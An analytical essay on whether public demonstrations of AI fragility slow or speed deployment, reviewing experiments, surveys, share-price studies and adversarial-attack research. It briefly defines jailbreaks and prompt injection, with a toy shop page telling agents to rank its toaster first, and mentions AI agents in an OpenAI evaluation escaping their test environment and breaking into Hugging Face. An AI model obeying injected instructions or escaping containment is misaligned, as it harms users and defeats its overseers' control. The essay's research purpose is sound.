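# Does publicizing AI fragility slow deployment or accelerate it?

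## How a public demonstration of AI fragility could change deployment

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can fail badly when they receive misleading inputs, when users deliberately misuse them, or when they face situations their developers did not foresee. Many of these failures become public through research papers, news reports, accidents on public roads, or companies pointing out flaws in a competitor's product. People disagree about how this publicity affects the spread of AI. It may make users and regulators more cautious, which could reduce the system's use or delay its release. It may also lead the developer to repair the system, which then reaches more people than before, or it may help a competitor gain users.

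Part of the disagreement comes from people using different precedents. *Accountability in AI* (2021), a paper on regulating AI industry by industry, mentions the accidents that derailed the development of nuclear power. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, prefers the comparison with aviation. In a talk covered by The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026), he called some accidents unavoidable with new technology and cited two US agencies, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Transportation Safety Board, as models for learning from them. On the nuclear precedent, a few well-publicized failures can hold back a whole technology, whereas on the aviation precedent, investigating each crash makes flying safer and more people fly. But the aviation approach requires investigators to be able to find the cause of a crash and manufacturers to be able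 to remove it from every aircraft, and the equivalent may not be possible with AI.

People also disagree because they are watching different actors, so their claims can both be true. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption, which is a claim about the public. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, predicts that developers will be reluctant to abandon a very expensive system over a single failed check, and will probably adjust the training and try again.

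A public demonstration might also change very little. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, asked whether anyone would care about one well-known weakness of AI assistants while it had caused no economic harm big enough to make headlines. He was discussing Johann Rehberger's essay on the "normalization of deviance", Diane Vaughan's term for how organizations ignore safety rules, get away with it, and come to treat this as normal. If Rehberger is right, companies could learn from a long run of harmless demonstrations that they can tolerate the weakness.

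### Terms

An AI system is fragile if it tends to fail badly under inputs or conditions that an attacker or an unusual situation can supply, even if it performs well on average. The FAR.AI essay gives the example of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. Nobody could have predicted that result from KataGo's record against strong human players.

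A public demonstration is a published paper, report, stunt or reported accident that shows a specific system failing. The term excludes general warnings, such as the call for a slowdown in AI development that leading AI executives made in September 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026). Such warnings may also affect deployment, but they concern AI in general and don't identify a particular product for buyers to avoid.

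*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards institute NIST, counts a model as deployed once it enters a live environment, for instance as part of a business application. That yes-or-no definition is too coarse to detect a slowdown, which is better measured by release dates, the number of users, vehicles or tasks, and how freely the system can act unsupervised. These measures can move in opposite directions. A company may respond to a demonstration by keeping every customer but requiring a person to approve each purchase the system makes.

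An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The FAR.AI essay describes a toy case in which a self-driving car keeps circling the block whenever it passes a certain sequence of stickers on road signs. The passenger loses some time, but nobody gets hurt.

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. For example, if a homework helper is designed to give hints but never the answer, a pupil who finds a way to get the answer has jailbroken it. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, so discovering one undoes far more of the protection than an ordinary one would.

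In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows them against its user's wishes. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks such as browsing or sending email on a user's behalf. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare toasters, and one shop has hidden a line on its page telling agents to rank its toaster first. If the agent obeys, the user gets bad advice. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly and call this version indirect, because the attacker controls the page and never talks to the agent. Unlike a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, this attack harms the user.

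Autonomous vehicles can fail without an attacker. An unusual situation, such as a street parade, can cause a driverless taxi to stop in the middle of a junction and hold up a bus for ten minutes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a simpler example of the same problem, in which a program trained only to tell cats from dogs cannot recognize a fish.

An attack differs from an accident in that someone deliberately looks for the bad input, rather than it arising by chance. The number of accidents depends on how often unusual conditions arise, which a company can estimate from past use. But the number of attacks depends on who knows about the flaw and wants to exploit it, so publicizing the flaw can lead to more attacks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also points out that firms can insure themselves against accidents they cause, but nobody can buy such cover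 for deliberate attacks or misuse.

Some events are hard to classify as either attacks or accidents. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, AI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was an attack on Hugging Face, but for OpenAI it looks more like an accident. The insurance paper had already listed a similar invented case under accidents, in which a model escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

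### Four routes from demonstration to deployment

A public demonstration of AI fragility can reduce deployment of a product by making users and buyers hold back, as when a hospital postpones a contract or a passenger takes an ordinary taxi. Overall use of AI falls only if those customers do without AI, and many may switch to another supplier. Some reluctance also has other causes. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that people's illusion of being above-average drivers slows the adoption of autonomous vehicles, which Slotkin thinks could save tens of thousands of lives a year. If this is correct, some of the hesitation after a robotaxi crash existed before the crash, and slower deployment results in more deaths.

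Regulators can restrict a system, as in California's suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise's driverless permits and the suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. This again reduces deployment at first, but the longer-term effect is less certain. A CSET primer on attacks against machine learning leaves policymakers to judge when deployment is safe and says the vulnerabilities are no reason to prohibit the technology. Policymakers can decide to permit deployment with conditions, and buyers who were waiting for official approval may then go ahead.

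Developers can harden the system, which means making it more difficult to exploit, with anything from a narrow patch to a redesign. A common method is to add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Hardening can slow deployment or speed it up. It takes time, which may delay a release, and it can make the product worse at its ordinary job. In an example from the FAR.AI essay, a defence against adversarial examples cut accuracy on unaltered photographs of faces from 99.43% to 94%. But hardening can also remove the reason for holding a product back. Bengio and colleagues report that, after pre-release tests, several AI companies could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added safeguards and released the models in 2025. Because the companies ran those tests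 themselves, the case shows how developers respond to a known danger but not what public pressure adds.

It is also uncertain how much developers can repair. According to CSET, disclosure practices developed over 40 years have often shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw in ordinary software and its repair. Flaws in machine learning are frequently different, and developers often cannot patch them in the same way. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) also warns against assuming that publication favours the defender in AI just because it often does in software. Some developers may not attempt a repair at all. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues found denial common enough in reports of AI incidents to include it in a separate category. They argue that denial protects a company's reputation and can prolong the harm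 by delaying information that regulators and courts need.

A public demonstration can also increase deployment. A rival whose product lacks the flaw, or has a flaw nobody has yet shown, can win the customers who leave, and may launch earlier to do so. Torreggiani and colleagues argue that competition already pushes AI into use faster than people can control it. The repaired product can also spread further, because buyers now trust it with more. This may lead to risk compensation, in which people take more risk because a protection has made each unit of activity safer. Suppose hardening halves the chance of failure per task and customers respond by handing over three times as many tasks. The expected number of failures is then 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times what it was. Rivals do not always gain, however. A failure can spill over to other companies or the whole technology, and a bad enough accident may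 frighten the rivals' customers as well.

### Why the net effect is hard to measure

All four routes can operate after the same demonstration. Their combined effect is the difference between the level of deployment that follows the demonstration and the level that would have followed without it. Nobody can observe the second level. *Accountability in AI* describes the same difficulty with early regulation, which may help or hurt AI, and concludes that "we may never be truly sure which".

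The usual remedy is to find a comparison group that was not exposed to the event, but this is difficult for AI. News about a well-known model reaches nearly all of its buyers at the same time. There is also no supply of sound products to compare with the fragile ones. According to the FAR.AI essay, no known machine learning system for a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. A comparison product is therefore usually one whose flaws have had less publicity. Researchers and journalists also tend to pick popular systems, which were already growing fast.

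A public demonstration's effect on AI use is hard to see while use is growing for other reasons. At least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems by February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, and new abilities and lower prices attract users even when the news is bad. A hypothetical assistant with 100 million users and growth of 5% a month would normally reach 105 million a month later. If it reaches only 103 million after an embarrassing demonstration, the company can still announce record use, even though the demonstration may have reduced the total by 2 million.

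Incident counts do not solve this problem. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites figures from Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Adoption also rose, but this does not show that incidents encourage adoption, because wider use leads to more incidents and greater attention means more of them are reported. *The Watchtower Imperative* takes the rise as a sign that deployment is growing faster than the capacity to check systems. That may be so, but without knowing how much AI was used, we cannot tell from the counts whether each use has become more or less safe.

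A list of famous cases will exaggerate the average effect of publicizing AI fragility, because people remember the demonstration after which a company withdrew its product and forget the many papers after which nothing changed.

The answer also depends on whose deployment one measures and for how long. If half of a company's customers move to a rival, that company's deployment falls but the industry's total does not. If a product is withdrawn for three weeks and returns with stronger safeguards and permission to do more, deployment would appear to slow over one month but accelerate over two years.

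### Kinds of evidence, from strongest to weakest

Comparison groups give the best available estimate of the missing D₀. The standard method subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected one. If robotaxi rides fall by 10% in the city where a crash happened and grow by 5% in a similar city, the estimated effect is −15 percentage points. The estimate becomes less accurate the more the news affects the second city. If rides there would have grown by 8% had nobody read about the crash, the true effect is −18 points, and the comparison misses the 3 points that rides lost in both cities.

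An event study estimates the effect of news by comparing a share's price change with the change predicted from the overall market's movement. For example, a share that usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market should fall by 1.2% on a day when the market falls by 1%. If it falls by 5.2%, the analyst attributes the extra 4 percentage points to the news, provided that nothing else about the company came out that day. The method is good at identifying when an effect occurred. But share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn, which is only an indirect measure of how many people will use its product, and the method can't be applied to a company without traded shares.

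In an experiment, researchers show a report of an AI failure to randomly chosen participants and something neutral to the rest, then compare their answers. Because the groups are random, researchers can attribute the difference to the report, and no other method is better for testing whether a report changes readers' minds. Experiments are weaker evidence about deployment, because most record what people say they would do a few minutes after reading, while a purchasing department decides months later with a salesperson present.

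Case histories follow one demonstration through letters, orders, patches and relaunches. They can show which route was at work, and when a regulator's order cites the failure as its ground, there is little doubt why the service stopped that day. But they cannot show what would have happened otherwise, and they are the evidence most skewed toward famous cases. Collecting thousands of them only partly helps. Popchanovska and colleagues gathered 9,705 entries from three incident databases, each represented by one media article, and classified the reported responses in 6,893 of them. Between 76.9 and 80.5% of the classified entries mentioned at least one response from four groups: corrections and restrictions, legal or regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance or denial. A rival's decision to launch earlier would seldom appear in an article about another company's failure. The data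 also include only what the press reported, so a recorded restriction may have lasted a year, or the company may have announced it and done nothing.

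## How users, buyers and investors respond to published failures

News of a failure reduces the use of an AI system only if people hear about it, think worse of the system, and act on that opinion. Many users never hear the news, some decide that the flaw doesn't affect them, and others stay because the alternative is slower or more expensive. Psychologists have mainly studied how opinions change, in experiments where everyone learns of the failure and switching takes no time or money.

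### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well past business students had done relative to their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw how far off they were, another saw the model's predictions and errors, a third did both, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

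Participants would have earned $1.78 on average using the model's predictions, compared with $1.38 using their own. Yet those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues call this preference for a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm "algorithm aversion."

Their largest experiment had 1,036 online participants, who ranked US states by number of airline passengers. People's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. *Reproducing the original findings*, a recalculation from the published data, gives the number of people in each group who bet on the model. The percentages below are calculated from those numbers.

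| What participants saw first | Participants | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 253 | 44% |
| Both | 255 | 42% |

With the groups pooled, 57% of those who had not seen the model's errors chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. Seeing the errors therefore reduced the share of people choosing the model by about a quarter, even though it was still the much better forecaster.

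Loss of confidence explains part of this. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. People's confidence in themselves changed little after they saw their own, larger errors. But those who had seen the model perform were about equally confident in the model and the human, and most still chose the human. An AI product may therefore need to seem clearly better than a person to keep its users after a visible mistake.

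The experiment leaves out a common reason for using AI, which is to save work. Participants had to make their own predictions whichever option they chose, so the model saved them no effort. Someone who gives up a chatbot that drafts their letters would have to go back to writing them unaided. The participants also watched a model make ordinary errors, which is different from reading that an attacker has broken a product they have used without trouble for a year.

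*Reproducing the original findings* confirms the arithmetic of the largest experiment but adds no new participants. Dietvorst and colleagues had run that experiment as a larger repeat of an earlier one, after getting weaker results in similar studies. The effect among people who had seen the model perform better was not statistically significant in the earlier version (p = 0.11) but was in the larger one (p = 0.002).

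Later research has found that the effect shrinks under some conditions. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites work by Berger and colleagues in which people avoided an erring algorithm no more than an erring human if the algorithm could learn. Users might similarly forgive a developer who visibly repairs a flaw, although having engineers patch a system is not quite the same as the system learning from its mistakes.

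People's reactions also depend on what they consider normal. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) asked 594 people to judge a fictitious test of college admissions. Either a human officer or an algorithm tried to pick out 30 former students who had failed to graduate, and missed 16 of them. The researchers told some participants that human officers were the usual method, in place for ten years and common across the field, and told the others the same about algorithms. Participants then rated the mistake on six-point scales for seriousness and concern.

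When humans were the usual method, participants scored the algorithm's mistake 5.01 and the identical human mistake 4.23, with higher scores meaning harsher judgments. When algorithms were the usual method, the scores were 4.91 and 4.60, so the gap fell from 0.78 to 0.31. Most of that change came from harsher judgments of the human, since the algorithm's score fell by only 0.10. If this carries over to real products, people will still regard AI failures as serious once AI is common, but will be less inclined to go back to a person. The participants' recommendations for the future fit this reading, since they turned against the human who erred when algorithms were the usual method. A technology would then lose more users to a demonstration of its failures early in its spread than later. The researchers did not preregister the experiment (publish their analysis plan beforehand), and no participant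 had to live with the choice.

Researchers and journalists also tend to publicize the errors that look absurd, so public demonstrations are not a random sample of a system's errors. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found in four experiments that people rely less on an algorithm after it makes a blatant mistake, one that even people with little expertise confidently recognize. *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), an abstract on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, offers an explanation. In laboratory experiments, people assumed that whatever is difficult for humans is also difficult for AI. They therefore took failure at an easy task as strong evidence that the system would fail at harder ones, but a chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word may still write sound computer code.

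However, people are sometimes right to avoid a system after an absurd failure. A buyer can learn little about average performance from an adversarial example, but a good deal about what an attacker could do. A family sorting holiday photographs can ignore that risk, but a bank that checks customers' identities from photographs can't, even if the system is usually more accurate than the bank's staff.

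### From one failed system to others

A failure can also reduce demand for products that weren't involved in it. Longoni and colleagues studied this spillover in 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants, mostly on AI in government. In one, 205 people read an article, based on a real case in Arkansas, about a disabled woman whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely a different algorithm, or a different person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

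The average was 5.32 for the other algorithm and 4.84 for the other person, a difference of 0.36 times the typical spread of the answers (d = 0.36). If we picked one reader of each version at random, the reader of the algorithm version would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. The researchers found almost the same effect with similar articles in a nationally representative sample of 300 Americans (d = 0.35) and among 202 people with a background in computing or high technology (d = 0.34). In a later experiment, participants who scored well on a quiz about AI generalized as much as those who scored badly.

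Longoni and colleagues attribute this to people seeing algorithms as similar. Participants rated the similarity of algorithms doing such work at 5.60 out of 7, and that of people doing it at 4.46. When they told participants that states use different contractors and that the algorithms have little in common, the ratings for another algorithm and another person were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A company could therefore limit the damage from a competitor's failure by explaining how its own system differs.

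The seller could also have a person make the final decision. In another experiment, participants rated the chance of error at 5.39 for an algorithm that made the final decision on disability benefits, and at 4.30 for one that made an initial calculation and left the decision to a person. This change would keep the customer but let the system do less without supervision.

The paper calls the effect overgeneralization because government agencies get their systems from many suppliers. That argument is weaker for products built on the same few models, or for a flaw that nearly all models share. Someone who hears about a prompt injection against one AI agent and becomes wary of others is probably right to do so.

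Three of the experiments also asked participants how likely they were to apply for a service if they needed it, on a scale from 1 (likely) to 7 (unlikely). For disability benefits, the averages were 3.15 after reading about an algorithm's failure and 2.63 after reading about a person's. Among 201 people who had young children or were expecting one, the averages for a family benefit were 3.97 and 2.93. For a consumer complaints service, they were 4.36 and 3.56. These differences are moderate, and in the first two cases the average participant was still more willing than unwilling to apply after reading about an algorithm's failure.

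Every participant in these experiments read about a failure, so we cannot separate how much the article reduced demand from the effect of a dislike of algorithms that people already had. In the disability experiment, expecting more errors accounted for only 0.13 of the 0.52-point difference in willingness to apply. The rest may come from an existing reluctance to let an algorithm decide.

### Stated fear and actual use

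Surveys taken before and after a real accident avoid the artificial setting, although they have no comparison group either. The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The share who said they would fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% late that year, then rose to 73% in the spring of 2018, shortly after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A Tesla driver using the company's driver-assistance system also died that March, so the Uber crash may not explain the whole increase. The share had already dropped 15 points before either death, so a ten-point change was not unusual for this question. It was 71% in 2019 and 61% in 2025.

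Such figures are a poor guide to how many people will ride. Axios' *Robotaxi hopefuls work to overcome their rivals' sins* (2024) reported that accidents such as the one involving a Cruise robotaxi in October 2023 had shaken public confidence in the technology. It also reported that Waymo had just opened its driverless service in Los Angeles and planned to be in four major cities by the end of the year. Waymo's co-chief executive said tens of thousands of people were already using autonomous driving each week.

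A new service can grow quickly while many people fear it, because it needs only a small share of the public as customers. Suppose a city has a million adults and 61% of them refuse to ride in a robotaxi. A fleet of 500 cars, each giving 20 rides a day, can provide 10,000 rides a day. The other 390,000 adults would use all of them if each rode once every 39 days. Fear would limit use only once the fleet was large enough to need the reluctant customers, and by then many of them would have seen the cars operating for years.

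Research on the acceptance of self-driving cars has the same weakness. Rafe and Das (2026) review this literature in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* and report that trust is the best predictor of acceptance. In one study they cite, a model that included trust explained 68% of the variation in people's intention to use the cars. But intention is also measured by survey, and people who give one favourable answer about a technology tend to give others.

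Rafe and Das also argue that researchers have paid too little attention to what people think of human drivers. Using a nationally representative US survey, they found that among people with the same attitude to AI, those who worried about dangerous driving where they lived rated AI drivers slightly better. But people with this worry were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which lowered their rating of AI drivers, and the two effects almost cancelled out. News of a robotaxi crash may therefore do less harm where people already think badly of human drivers, but the survey only weakly supports this.

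Chatbots are the clearest case of growth despite published failures. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The second figure is not limited to ChatGPT, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the growth is still very large. Researchers published jailbreaks throughout this period. OpenAI might have gained even more users without them, but the steady flow of jailbreak reports was not enough to stop mass adoption.

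One likely reason is that a jailbreak seldom harms the person using the product. A student who reads that someone tricked a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions learns nothing about whether it will help with an essay. A prompt injection can harm the user directly, for example by making an agent send their private email to a stranger. If users respond mainly to their own risk, reports of prompt injection should reduce demand more than reports of jailbreaks, especially as people connect agents to their email and bank accounts.

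Users may also give their own experience of a product more weight than anything they read about it. This conflicts less than it first appears to with the results of Dietvorst and colleagues. Their participants gave up a tool that saved them no time for a human forecast they had to make anyway, whereas someone who gives up a chatbot has to find another way to do the work. The Chinese company DeepSeek also gained users quickly despite poor results in safety tests.

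### What companies say and what they adopt

A company has more reason than a private user to take a security report seriously, because it is responsible for its customers' data and can be sued. Companies say they are worried. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 87% of respondents called AI-related vulnerabilities the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. Yet in McKinsey's 2025 survey, *The State of AI*, 88% of respondents said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one business function, up from 78% a year earlier.

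The worry seems to have affected how companies adopt AI more than whether they do. The World Economic Forum found that 64% of organizations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools, up from 37% in the previous year's survey. Such a check may delay a purchase by some weeks or rule out a supplier. It may also make a cautious company willing to buy, in which case the publicity that led to the check has helped increase deployment.

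These surveys are weak evidence of how published failures affect adoption. The two organizations questioned different people, and neither asked whether a particular report had changed a decision. Using AI in one business function can also mean anything from a few employees summarizing documents to an agent that pays invoices. A company could drop a planned agent because of a security report, keep using AI for summaries, and still count as an adopter.

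### Share prices

Investors try to anticipate what customers will do, so a fall in a company's share price after a failure may show that they expect it to lose business. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, set out what a published flaw costs the company that sells the software:

cost to the vendor = cost of patching + λ × cost to users

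λ (lambda) is the share of users' losses that the vendor bears through lost sales, a damaged reputation or legal liability. Suppose a patch costs $2 million and users lose $100 million. If λ is 0.05, the flaw costs the vendor 2 + 0.05 × 100 = $7 million. If customers can easily leave and λ is 0.5, it costs $52 million. The same flaw can therefore matter far more to a company with strong competitors than to one whose customers cannot easily leave.

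An event study usually covers several days, because news may leak early or take time to spread. The share in the earlier example normally moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. If the market moves by −1%, +0.5% and 0% over the three days around the news, the share should move by −1.2%, +0.6% and 0%. If it actually moves by −1.7%, +0.1% and +0.2%, the differences, called abnormal returns, are −0.5, −0.5 and +0.2 percentage points. Their sum, −0.8 points, is the estimated effect of the news. Researchers then average such estimates across many companies, since any single share can move that much by chance.

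Telang and Wattal applied the method to about 146 announcements of software flaws at 18 companies. On the day of an announcement, the company lost an average of 0.63% of its market value, or about $0.86 billion. These figures imply a typical company value of roughly $137 billion, so very large companies must have dominated the sample. The loss was about 0.8 percentage points greater when no patch was available, but not clearly greater when an outsider had found the flaw. If AI followed the same pattern, losses would be larger than for ordinary software, since AI flaws are often harder to patch.

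Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. They found that the failures reduced the companies' value, and that small companies lost proportionally more than large ones. Failures of accuracy did the most damage, followed by safety, privacy and fairness. This order would make sense if investors think customers care most about whether a product does its job. Losses were also larger in more recent years, which is some evidence against Rehberger's worry that people grow used to AI weaknesses. However, he was writing about demonstrations that did no visible harm, and these were failures of services in use.

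In *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) estimate that five US banks and financial companies had an average short-term loss of 21.04% after AI incidents, more than thirty times the loss that Telang and Wattal found for software flaws. This is not a believable estimate of what an AI failure normally costs. With only five companies, one disaster can produce such an average. If four lost 5% and the fifth lost 85.2%, the mean would be 21.04%. They also found that companies with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower cash flow than others, so some may have been in trouble for other reasons. Their estimate of the spillover to the rest of the financial industry, a loss of 0.13% over three days, is more plausible but very small.

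More careful work on cyber incidents casts doubt on the smaller estimates too. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) examined 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The average loss over three days was between 0.7 and 0.9%, in line with earlier studies. The usual calculation treats each company's result as independent evidence, but shares in similar companies tend to move together. News of an attack can also make prices more volatile, so a large movement is less surprising than on a quiet day. Researchers who ignore either problem will be too confident that the average loss is real.

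Even a slight correlation between companies' results can make an average loss statistically insignificant. Suppose that chance alone typically moves a company's three-day result by 3.5 percentage points. The average of 167 independent results would then typically vary by 3.5/√167 = 0.27 points. An average loss of 0.8 points is about three times that, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this ratio, the t-statistic, is above 1.96. Now suppose that the results of any two companies have a correlation of 0.012, the average that Celeny and colleagues found in the part of share movements that the market doesn't explain. The uncertainty grows by a factor of √(1 + 166 × 0.012) = 1.73, to 0.47 points, and the ratio falls to 1.7, so the same average loss is no longer significant.

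In the real data, the volatility correction mattered more. For a subset of 126 incidents at 48 companies, the absolute t-statistic fell from 2.58 to 2.10 after correcting for correlation, and to 1.23 after also correcting for volatility. The best estimate of the loss was still about 0.8%, but 126 incidents are too few to tell a loss of that size from chance. The result therefore doesn't show that cyber incidents are harmless to share prices.

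The AI results probably need the same two corrections. AI failures that make the news are likely to involve large technology companies, whose shares tend to move together, and Song and colleagues studied only 120 failures. Their finding of a negative effect may be correct, but unless it holds after both corrections, it is weak evidence that the average failure costs a company anything. Their comparisons between small groups of failures are weaker still. Telang and Wattal published their results five years before the method that Celeny and colleagues use to make both corrections at once, so the 0.63% loss for software flaws is also less certain than it looks.

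Data breaches stood out from the other cyber incidents. Companies lost about 1.2 to 1.3% after a breach, a loss that was significant at the 5% level in one of the two versions of the analysis. Telang and Wattal had likewise found larger losses for flaws that could expose confidential information. By analogy, a prompt injection that leaks customers' records should worry investors more than a jailbreak that produces an offensive poem. However, privacy failures ranked below accuracy and safety failures in Song and colleagues' results, which fits this analogy poorly.

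## Adversarial examples: why laboratory attacks changed research more than adoption

Researchers have been publishing adversarial examples against deep neural networks since 2013, longer than they have been publishing jailbreaks or prompt injections. This history shows how large the gap can be between a demonstrated weakness and a realized loss. Researchers demonstrate a weakness by showing that a system fails on a certain input, but a loss occurs only when someone uses such an input against a system in service and its owner or users lose money, data or safety. If stickers on a stop sign fool a car's camera nine times in ten, the damage also depends on how many people put stickers on stop signs and whether the driver notices in time.

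### From altered pictures to Go programs

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) reported that networks which recognized ordinary pictures well could misread altered copies that looked the same to a person. They suggested that such inputs almost never occur by chance but lie very close to nearly every ordinary picture. This would explain why normal testing misses them, and it means the weakness hardly matters until somebody looks for it.

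Later researchers moved the attack from image files to physical objects. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A research model that labels pictures of signs mistook it for their chosen sign in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames filmed from a moving vehicle. The model was not driving the vehicle. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) soon reported, using data that Eykholt and colleagues had shared, that the altered signs did not fool standard detectors, which have to find a sign within a whole scene.

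Popular accounts left out these limits. MIT Technology Review wrote that a researcher had used stickers to trick a self-driving car into reading a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. The public therefore heard about a more alarming result than the one in the paper, which makes it more striking that adoption changed little.

In March 2019, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* described attacks on the driver-assistance system of a Tesla already on sale. Stickers on the road led the car into the oncoming lane, and a specially made image switched on the windshield wipers. The researchers also broke into the car's software and steered it with a gamepad.

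Tesla said it had fixed the main flaw behind the gamepad attack with security updates in 2017 and 2018, and that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research. It called the lane test "not a real-world concern", because a driver can take over at any time and should be ready to. It dismissed the wiper test because the researchers had placed a television directly in front of the windshield. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla also praised the effort behind the report but said it did not qualify for a bug bounty.

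Tesla fixed the ordinary software flaw but announced no fix for the two flaws in image recognition. Its argument about the lane test was reasonable, since the attack required someone to tamper with the road and a driver to ignore the result. But the argument depends on having a driver, so Tesla can't use it for the driverless cars it wants to build.

Attacks on Go programs tested whether greater skill would eliminate the vulnerability. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. Their attacking program still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat any human. The same strategy worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it themselves. Yet the attacking program lost to amateurs, who didn't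 make the blunders it relied on.

KataGo's developer began adding positions from the attack to the program's training in December 2022. Later versions defended well against the original attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports how those versions did against newly trained attackers.

| KataGo version | Search steps per move | Games won by the attacker |
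|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The repair made the attack less reliable but didn't remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues then tried a more thorough defence, in which attacker and defender trained against each other for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, still won 81% of its games against the final defender at a moderate search setting. Rebuilding the program around a different type of network didn't stop the attack either. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a robust Go program may be possible but will probably need significant design changes.

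KataGo has had a publicly known and unrepaired weakness for years, but few of its users have any reason to stop using it. A player who reviews a game with it needs good advice about ordinary positions, and ordinary opponents don't play like the attacker.

### Effects on research and government

The number of papers on adversarial examples grew sharply. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who studies attacks on AI, put the total at more than 1,000 in a reading guide last updated in November 2019 (Carlini, 2018). His public list of the papers had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. Waseda's continuation of the list had added 2,806 by September 1, 2026, or about 240 a month, compared with an average of roughly 180 over the preceding six years. The comparison is rough because a program now selects the papers. Many recent titles concern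 robots, language models and prompt injection.

Much of this work showed that earlier defences did not hold. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) broke seven of nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) counts more than thirty published defences that later analysis found ineffective. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) found 21 attack papers but only 4 defence papers at two security conferences in 2023, and argues that the failure of earlier defences made reviewers too distrustful of new ones. If so, publicity about fragility has discouraged some of the work meant to repair it. But a simpler explanation for the imbalance is that an attacker needs only one input that works, while a defence has to withstand them all.

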